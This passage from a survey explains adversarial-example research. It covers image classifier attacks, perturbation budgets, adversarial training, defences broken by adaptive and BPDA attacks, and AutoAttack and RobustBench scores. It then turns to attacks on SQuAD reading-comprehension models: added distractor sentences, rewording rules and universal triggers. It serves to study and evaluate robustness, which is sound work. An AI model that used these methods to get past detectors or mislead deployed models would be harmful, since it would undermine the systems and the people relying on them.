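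The same team won both attack tracks. Its attack took repeated gradient steps, like PGD, but each step also kept some of the direction of the earlier ones. For the untargeted track, the team attacked eight networks at once, reasoning that a change that fooled all of them would probably fool an unknown one too. This attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline.

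### Where the usual budgets came from

The MNIST budget is large because each pixel essentially means "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues used this to justify 0.25, arguing that a classifier should cope with values that vary over a range of 0.5, as people do. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. The budget cannot go much higher, because an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same shade of grey.

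Mądry and colleagues also used 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They published code for both datasets and challenged other researchers to break their networks, which probably helped make the two budgets standard. For example, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) copied both in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*.

The origin of the usual ImageNet figure, 4/255, is harder to trace. Early ImageNet experiments used budgets from one intensity step, in the panda picture, to 16/255, in the competition, where 4/255 was the smallest of four budgets. The figure looks more like a convention than the result of a calculation, although larger images might need smaller budgets if tiny changes add up across pixels.

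The largest L2 change that each budget allows is ε√n, where n is the number of values.

| Dataset | Values per image | Budget ε | Steps out of 255 | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 8 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 |

An attacker may change each value twice as much on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, but the largest possible L2 change is less than a third as big. The three budgets are therefore different tests. Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't mean their MNIST network was twice as robust.

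Matching the L2 figures would not make the scores comparable either, because L2 size poorly predicts what people notice and the datasets have different classes.

### Does the weakness lie in the model or in the data?

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, removed the difference in budgets. They enlarged MNIST digits to the size and format of CIFAR-10 images, then trained the same three types of network on each dataset, 20 times per type, with matching initial weights. They attacked all of them with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3 and calculated

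R = (1 / (0.3 × A(0))) ∫ A(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3,

where A(ε) is accuracy at budget ε. Dividing by the clean accuracy A(0) cancels the head start of a model that does better on unaltered images. R is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0.5 if accuracy falls steadily to zero, whether it started at 80% or 99%.

The fully trained MNIST networks were more robust for all three types. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the task, the researchers then blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts. Some networks learned to name the digit and others the object. Both groups saw the same kind of image, but the digit networks were more robust, so the task matters. Networks trained on blends were generally less robust than those trained on the original pictures for the same task, which suggests that the images matter too. This second comparison is weaker evidence because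 blending halves each picture's contrast, which makes the same ε larger relative to the remaining contrast. Kunhardt and colleagues also acknowledge that FGSM is a weak attack and that stronger ones might give different results.

Ding and colleagues kept the task the same but "saturated" CIFAR-10 images by pushing each pixel value towards 0 or 1. At their level 16, a value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91 and a value of 0.4 becomes about 0.09, but the objects remain recognisable. They trained and tested new networks on the altered images with the usual budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed. By contrast, smoothing the edges of MNIST digits made robustness harder to achieve.

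A simplified case from the same paper shows how this can happen. Each image consists of 3,072 values drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first value is above 0.5, and in another, on whether the average of all the values is. A perfect classifier exists for both. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can fool the first classifier only when the first value is already close to 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images. The average of so many random values is nearly always close to 0.5, so the attacker can fool the second classifier on at least 91% of images.

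Robustness is harder to explain on real images. Ding and colleagues found versions of MNIST that had equal distances between classes but differed in robustness, which counted against their suspicion that saturation helps by moving the classes further apart. Networks can also be more robust on a harder dataset. Ordinary networks were 92.7% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, and 88.3% accurate on a version reduced to outlines. After adversarial training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines.

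Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number g(x) calculated from an image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it points to the right class on average, so E[y·g(x)] > 0. It is robust if it still does so after the worst change δ within the budget, so E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] > 0. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including faint patterns that people don't see and an attacker can easily reverse.

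To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would give it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained new networks on it and tested them on the original, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
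| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like would call the test dogs cats. The networks still did far better than chance, so they must have learned patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary images of the right class. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would rely on the same faint patterns.

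In the opposite experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a hardened network used. A network trained normally on these images was somewhat robust on the original test set, which supports their claim that vulnerability comes partly from the dataset.

One reply is that some adversarial examples really are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues report that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. They accept that their explanation doesn't cover such cases. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) attributes these "adversarial bugs" to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the faint patterns were as useful as ordinary features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from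 them alone.

The data cannot fully explain how vulnerable a network is to attack, because the training method also affects accuracy greatly on the same dataset. In the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary network was 6.4% accurate under the FGSM attack, while an adversarially trained one was 95.6% accurate.

### Are small pixel changes a good test?

The main argument for small-norm budgets is that they turn security into a problem with a definite answer. Mądry and colleagues write the defender's goal as

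min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss low. If the defender succeeds, the model resists every attack within S, including those that nobody has invented yet.

Exact rules also help researchers spot impossible claims. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. With that budget, an attacker could make all the images identical, so no classifier could be that robust. The paper had tested only FGSM, which failed to find this obvious attack.

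The argument against the norm is that it doesn't reliably measure whether people can still recognize a picture. It can allow changes that make the right answer unclear, in which case an "error" means little. The hardened MNIST network stayed fairly accurate under L2 changes of 4.5, which Mądry and colleagues thought large enough to confuse people. They consider better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research. The norm can also exclude changes that give people no trouble. Kurakin and colleagues warn that models trained to resist small changes to every pixel may fail on such pictures when someone makes large changes to the background.

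Many real attackers do not work with pixel values. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot control the camera's angle or the light, but he can make the sticker as conspicuous as he likes. A spammer who uploads an image controls every pixel, but has no original to stay close to. He can change the layout, the colours or the whole picture, as long as people can still read the advertisement.

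## How are defences scored on these datasets, and have the scores held up?

Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy. This score is only an upper bound on the defence's true robustness, so a better attack can lower it later. Better attacks have lowered the scores of many published defences, and some turned out to have almost no robustness. Adversarially trained networks have held up much better, though even the best fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and two-fifths of attacked ImageNet images.

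### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is an attempt to solve the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues set out, which is to find weights θ that keep the loss L low even under the worst change δ in the allowed set S. Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of B training images, the trainer first finds a change δᵢ to every image xᵢ that makes the current network's loss high. The weights then move a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss on the altered images:

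θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The labels yᵢ stay the same. Each batch needs fresh attacks, because new weights have new weaknesses.

Training on attacked images usually costs some clean accuracy. A popular variant called TRADES lets the trainer adjust this trade-off by minimising

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)),

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can shift the probabilities, and a larger β puts more weight on keeping them steady. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used β = 5 to train the network that leads the main CIFAR-10 ranking.

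### Defences that failed against new attacks

Some early defences tried to detect altered images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten such detectors and got past all of them. They included the detector in the loss that the attack optimises, so the attack searched for a change that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

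One of the detectors used principal component analysis, which breaks images down into patterns ranked by how much of the dataset's variation they explain. It could pick out altered MNIST digits because they contained unusually large amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always black in real MNIST digits but which an attack changes freely. The detector did not work on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank edges. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers not to test defences on MNIST alone.

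Other defences made the gradient useless to an attacker. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails against these defences even though adversarial examples still exist. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value of 0.54 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 0.03 still changes the classifier's input, because 0.57 rounds to 0.6. To find such changes, an attacker can run the classifier with the rounding but compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Athalye and colleagues called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence makes random changes to the image, the attacker can average the gradient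 over many runs.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

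After that, defenders knew they should try adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but many did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and their designers had all attempted adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

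The study of ICLR 2018 defences is the better guide to how common such failures were, because it covered every defence of the relevant kind at the conference. The result from Tramèr and colleagues shows that surviving the designer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust. It does not show that all defences fail, because they chose their thirteen to illustrate a variety of approaches.

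### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A good adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and one expert may try harder than another. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that reduces its step size when the loss stops rising. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR takes steps in the same way but uses a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio.
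- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

The second loss deals with networks that are extremely confident. A network gives each class a score z before turning the scores into probabilities. In its simplest form, the difference-of-logits ratio is

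DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is −(5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = −0.5. If a defender multiplies all the scores by 100, the predicted labels stay the same, but the probability of the correct class gets so close to 1 that a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The ratio is still −0.5, so the attack can continue.

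An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, give an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and a model that classifies 46 correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves robust accuracy at 58%. APGD-CE makes the model misclassify 19 of the 46, leaving 54%, and APGD-DLR adds one more, leaving 52%.

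Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. All but one scored lower than their original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, and it also offers most of the ranked models for download. A model must meet three conditions to enter:

- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general.
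- It must give the same output every time for the same input.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules exclude the most common ways of obfuscating gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge exceptions, such as randomised defences that come with a proof, so the rules can exclude a sound defence.

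Published defences differ greatly in robust accuracy on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking, which uses the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Four have a clean accuracy of 89% to 94% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% to 1.35%, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.0%. Two of the four appeared at major conferences. By contrast, the entry for Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, less than two points below the 45.8% they reported in 2017.

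### Can a defence overfit a fixed attack?

Researchers can tune a defence until its AutoAttack score rises. The score may rise because the model is more robust, or because AutoAttack misses more of the adversarial examples. The second case is like overfitting a test set, except that the defence fits the weaknesses of the attack. Croce and colleagues therefore invite other researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also displays a warning when its result looks unreliable.

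Some defences on the leaderboard add a component to a network that someone else had already hardened, so their scores can be compared with the original network's. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations around the average in the network's internal values. The table also includes CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes.

| Dataset and addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best attack |
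|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, MeanSparse on Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all five cases, the addition raised the score under AutoAttack, but a better attack lowered it below the original network's score. According to RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, the attack on MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA, the 2018 method for getting around obfuscated gradients. The attack on the neural ODE block was even simpler, because it reused adversarial images made for the original network.

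AutoAttack can also miss many adversarial examples when a defence makes the network's output change abruptly. One such defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It scored 18.50% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts.

Scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. Adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of eleven CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.13 points. A fixed attack therefore seems to measure these networks well, but a small gain from an unusual component is not credible until it has been tested with an adaptive attack.

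### Current scores

Robustness papers usually report a defended model's clean accuracy without the accuracy that normal training would have given. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
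| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with a normally trained network of the same architecture, or a similar one where no published figure exists. Similar losses in percentage points can be very different relative increases in errors. On clean ImageNet images, adversarial training raises the average error from about 18% to 27%, or roughly one and a half times as many mistakes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it raises the error from about 5% to 12.5%, or roughly two and a half times as many.

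More than half of the comparisons on the main CIFAR-10 ranking use a similar network, not the same one. Leaving these out changes the accuracy loss slightly, to 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100 the loss changes more, from 17.5 to 14.0 points, and only ten models remain. The ImageNet comparison uses published figures for all 30 architectures, but many of the figures Bunzel used are for models trained with an older recipe. Newer recipes can give higher accuracy, so the true loss may be larger than 8.5 points.

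These averages include models from as early as 2018. The best robust accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 ranking is 73.71%, from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. In the ImageNet table in RobustBench's documentation, the top two scores are 59.68% and 59.56%. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the two models differ by six images, which is too few to tell which is more robust.

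The leaderboard has slowed down. Bunzel notes that its newest model was from 2024 when he compiled his figures in July 2026. Researchers have since reported a higher AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, 74.97%, for a large vision transformer that is not in the ranking. Given the MeanSparse results in the table, that figure deserves some caution until others have attacked the model.

A good score also applies only to the kind of image change specified in the threat model. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage.

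### Different networks lead on different datasets

The 21 highest entries in the main CIFAR-10 ranking all use a wide residual network, alone or in combination with another network. A residual network has shortcuts that let information skip layers, and a wide one has many filters in each layer. For example, WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and 16 times the standard width. The best transformer ranks 44th, with a score of 57.58%.

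Vision transformers, Swin, ConvNeXt and variations on them take the first 16 places on ImageNet. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Swin is a transformer that does this mostly within small windows, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. The best wide residual network, from a method called *Robust Principles*, is 17th with 48.94%, although the same method is fourth on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 results alone are therefore a poor guide to which network to choose for larger photographs.

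Image size may be part of the reason. A transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gets 196 patches from a standard ImageNet photograph but four from a CIFAR-10 image. The transformer that reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which gives 256 patches. If its score holds up, the earlier ranking may have had more to do with how researchers adapted transformers to tiny images than with any weakness in transformers.

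Training also matters as much as architecture. Two models in the ImageNet ranking use the same network, Swin-B, but have robust accuracies of 38.30% and 56.16%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes could have a large effect, including using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that first cuts the image into patches. Because the leaderboard does not hold training constant, it can show which complete systems do best on each dataset, but not how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

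### Why most work stays on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the trainer must attack every image again each time the network sees it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as one without them. The largest ImageNet models need even more, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies these repeated attacks as the main obstacle to larger experiments.

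ImageNet-1k has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and a standard ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values, so one pass through the training set involves about 1,250 times as many values. The compute needed depends on the network, but the gap is large enough to explain why the main CIFAR-10 ranking has 98 models and the ImageNet one has 30. Researchers also save compute when training on ImageNet. For example, the four robust models in a recent comparison with people, described below, were trained with three attack steps instead of ten.

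CIFAR-10 has become expensive too, because recent gains have come partly from adding artificial training images. These results are all for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16:

| Artificial images added | Robust accuracy | Year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.14% | 2020 |
| 1 million | 64.20% | 2021 |
| 100 million | 66.10% | 2021 |
| 50 million, from a better image generator | 70.69% | 2023 |

The training methods also changed between these models, so the extra images do not explain all of the improvement. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Adding the same proportion to ImageNet would require nearly 8 billion images.

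### How high could the CIFAR-10 score go?

To find out whether more computing would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights. They used up to 100 million artificial images per network and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss. For perfect artificial images, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

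where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, a loss that no amount of scaling removes.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The researchers' best network took about 10²¹. The exact ceiling is very uncertain because it is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one style of training. It is safer to conclude that scaling up the methods of 2024 is a very slow way to improve on 74%. Better algorithms could change the curve, and the researchers matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing better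 sizes for the network and dataset.

They also showed people altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would label only about 90% of AutoAttack's images correctly, because the attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people disagreed about whether a picture labelled "horse" still showed a horse.

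The assumption that a change within the budget preserves the correct answer therefore sometimes fails on CIFAR-10, and even a model that classified exactly as people do would score below 100%. The best network misclassifies about 26% of attacked images. If the estimate is right, more than a third of those errors may be on images that no longer have a clear right answer.

The 10% figure may not apply to other models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on hardened networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, probably because an attacker has to change an object's visible shape to fool a hardened network. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as models improve. The researchers propose counting an attack only if the picture still fits its label, but this would require checking each picture, which the pixel budget was meant to avoid.

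### Do robust models classify images as people do?

People cope with most small pixel changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether models that also cope with them see images more as people do. They used four robust ImageNet models: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B transformer, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. They made images on which two of the models confidently disagreed, then asked people which model was right.

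For each pair of models, they chose two classes, A and B, from a list of eight that included lion, race car and container ship. An image generator produced candidate pictures x, and a search algorithm adjusted the generator's inputs to minimise

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. This sum is low only if one model is confident that the picture shows A and the other is confident that it shows B. The researchers kept 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two classes.

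People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority choice of the other nine participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each model matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it, which is no better than guessing. Even when all ten people agreed, the models matched them only about half the time.

The four scores had to average 50% because the two models always gave opposite answers, so each human answer matched exactly one of them. The experiment could still have found one model that people consistently sided with, but it did not. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with a simulation that such a model would have scored about 86%.

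Their test of 17 other robust models from RobustBench is more informative, because the researchers had not designed the pictures to fool these models. The models had clearly learned something about how people sort the pictures, but on average they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

These results are consistent with the models' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures were not limited to that region. The researchers also found no significant link between a model's accuracy under PGD and its agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

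## How did SQuAD shape adversarial testing of language models?

Attacks on images limit the size of the change to keep the correct answer the same. This does not work for text, where any change is visible and one added word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning. On SQuAD, an attacker can instead add misleading text elsewhere in the paragraph without changing the words of the answer. In 2017, an attack of this kind more than halved the average score of 16 published models.

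Later researchers reworded SQuAD's questions and searched for phrases that mislead a model on almost any paragraph. Others replaced words with synonyms, mostly in simpler text-classification datasets, but this often changed the text's meaning.

### Adding a sentence to the paragraph

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph and left the question and the original text unchanged. They avoided the middle because a new sentence there might separate a word such as "he" from the person it refers to.

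Their main attack, AddSent, generates the sentence in four steps. According to one SQuAD paragraph, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?"

1. The program changes words in the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "38" became "37" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" became "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
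2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a fixed fake answer, which for people was "Jeff Dean".
3. It combines the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules.
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's English, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the real answer.

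The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The question doesn't mention jerseys, so a crowd worker probably added that detail to make sense of the number. A BiDAF ensemble (several networks combined), a strong model at the time, answered "John Elway" before the change and "Jeff Dean" after it.

A question can have up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. The score under attack is therefore

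(1/N) Σᵢ min over s in Sᵢ of F1(f(pᵢ + s, qᵢ), aᵢ),

where pᵢ, qᵢ and aᵢ are the paragraph, question and correct answer, Sᵢ is the set of approved sentences, and f is the model. If no sentence passes the check, the original paragraph counts instead.

Jia and Liang also tried a weaker attack and a stronger one. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model. AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten positions repeatedly. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 most. This can take thousands of queries, and the attacker must be able to see the model's probabilities for different answers.

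### How far did scores fall?

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four models, using 1,000 random questions from SQuAD's development set. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

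They then ran AddSent on twelve other published models that they had not used while designing it. Across all 16 models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. AddOneSent lowered it to 46.6%, so most of the drop did not depend on choosing the sentence to suit the model.

The attack also changed which model scored highest. A ReasoNet ensemble led on unaltered paragraphs with 81.1% but fell to 39.4% under AddSent, while a single Mnemonic Reader fell from 78.5% to 46.6%. Jia and Liang suggest that Mnemonic Reader did better because one of its layers connects distant parts of the paragraph, which may help it find all the evidence for the correct answer.

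Models answered correctly under the AddSent attack more often when the question was short. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which the attack succeeded. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question, and changing one word of a short question may leave the added sentence with few words in common with the original. Models also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph exactly. Both results suggest that the models were selecting the sentence with the most words in common with the question.

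AddSent's sentences also worked on models they had not been chosen for, while AddAny's word sequences transferred less well. The sequences made for the single BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8%, but the other three models still scored between 46.4% and 60.5% on them.

### Did the sentences mislead people?

These scores are meaningful only if people can still find the right answer. Jia and Liang showed the questions to crowd workers and took the majority answer among three of them. People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs, 89.2% under AddOneSent and 79.5% under AddSent.

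The larger drop under AddSent comes mostly from the scoring method. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a paragraph, and different people answered each version. If each group of three has a 95% chance of answering correctly and the added sentences have no effect, the chance that all five groups are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Ordinary mistakes alone would therefore lower the score by about 18 points. AddOneSent uses only one version, so it is the fairer test of people.

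The wrong answers support this explanation. When AddSent made a model fail, the model took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people who answered wrongly. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that made the BiDAF ensemble fail and found only one that someone could take as an answer to the question.

### Oversensitive and overstable models

Jia and Liang argue that their attack exploits overstability, in which reading models treat sentences with different meanings as the same. This is the opposite of the weakness in image classifiers, which are oversensitive and treat pictures that look the same to a person as different. For example, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" share most of their words but are about different people and years. A model that mainly counts shared words can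 accept either as the answer to a question about Tesla.

The altered paragraphs are still adversarial examples, but the distinction between oversensitivity and overstability is useful because they call for different training. Teaching an oversensitive model to ignore small changes to words could make overstability worse, because an overstable model has to learn to notice changes.

### Training on the attack

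Jia and Liang tested whether a model could learn to resist AddSent. Using crowd workers for the whole training set was too expensive, so Jia and Liang ran only AddSent's first three steps to generate a rough sentence for each training example. They trained a BiDAF model on the original and altered examples and compared it with one trained on the originals alone.

They tested both models on AddSent and on a modified version that used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", and put the new sentence at the beginning of the paragraph.

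| Test paragraphs | Trained on originals | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The retrained model resisted the original attack well, but not a slightly changed version. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Adversarial training works better on images because the trainer generates new attacks for every batch, whereas Jia and Liang generated their training sentences once, before training, from a single pattern.

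### Rewording the question

SQuAD models were also oversensitive. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings x′ of a question x that keep its meaning but change the model's answer, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). They generated candidates by using translation models to turn questions into Portuguese or French and back into English, which often changes the wording slightly.

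They then looked for simple replacement rules that cause mistakes on many questions. Changing "What is" to "What's" made a model get 2% of its previously correct answers wrong, as did putting "So" before "what". Adding a second question mark made it get 3% wrong. For example, the model correctly answered "How long is the Rhine?" with "1,230 km", but when the question ended with two question marks, it answered "more than 1,050,000".

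These effects are much smaller than AddSent's, but they come from changes that ordinary users make without intending an attack. The percentages include only correct answers that became wrong. Some wrong answers may have become correct, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less.

Ribeiro and colleagues also retrained models on reworded examples, but used questions about pictures and film reviews instead of SQuAD. On inputs reworded by the same rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for picture questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews. Accuracy on unaltered inputs hardly changed. These results show, as Jia and Liang's did, that a model can learn to cope with known changes, but they don't show how it would handle a new kind of rewording.

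### One phrase for many paragraphs

AddSent generates a new sentence for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched for single phrases that would make a model give a chosen answer whatever the paragraph, much like the universal patterns for images. They call these phrases triggers, but they are not backdoor triggers, because nobody has tampered with the model's training.

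For a chosen answer ỹ, the attacker wants the phrase t that minimises

E[L(ỹ, f(t; x))],

the average loss over many inputs x with t in front of them. Words have no in-between values, so an attacker cannot take small gradient steps as in an image. A language model does, however, represent each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. If the phrase contains a word with embedding e, replacing it with a word that has embedding e′ changes the loss by approximately

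(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL.

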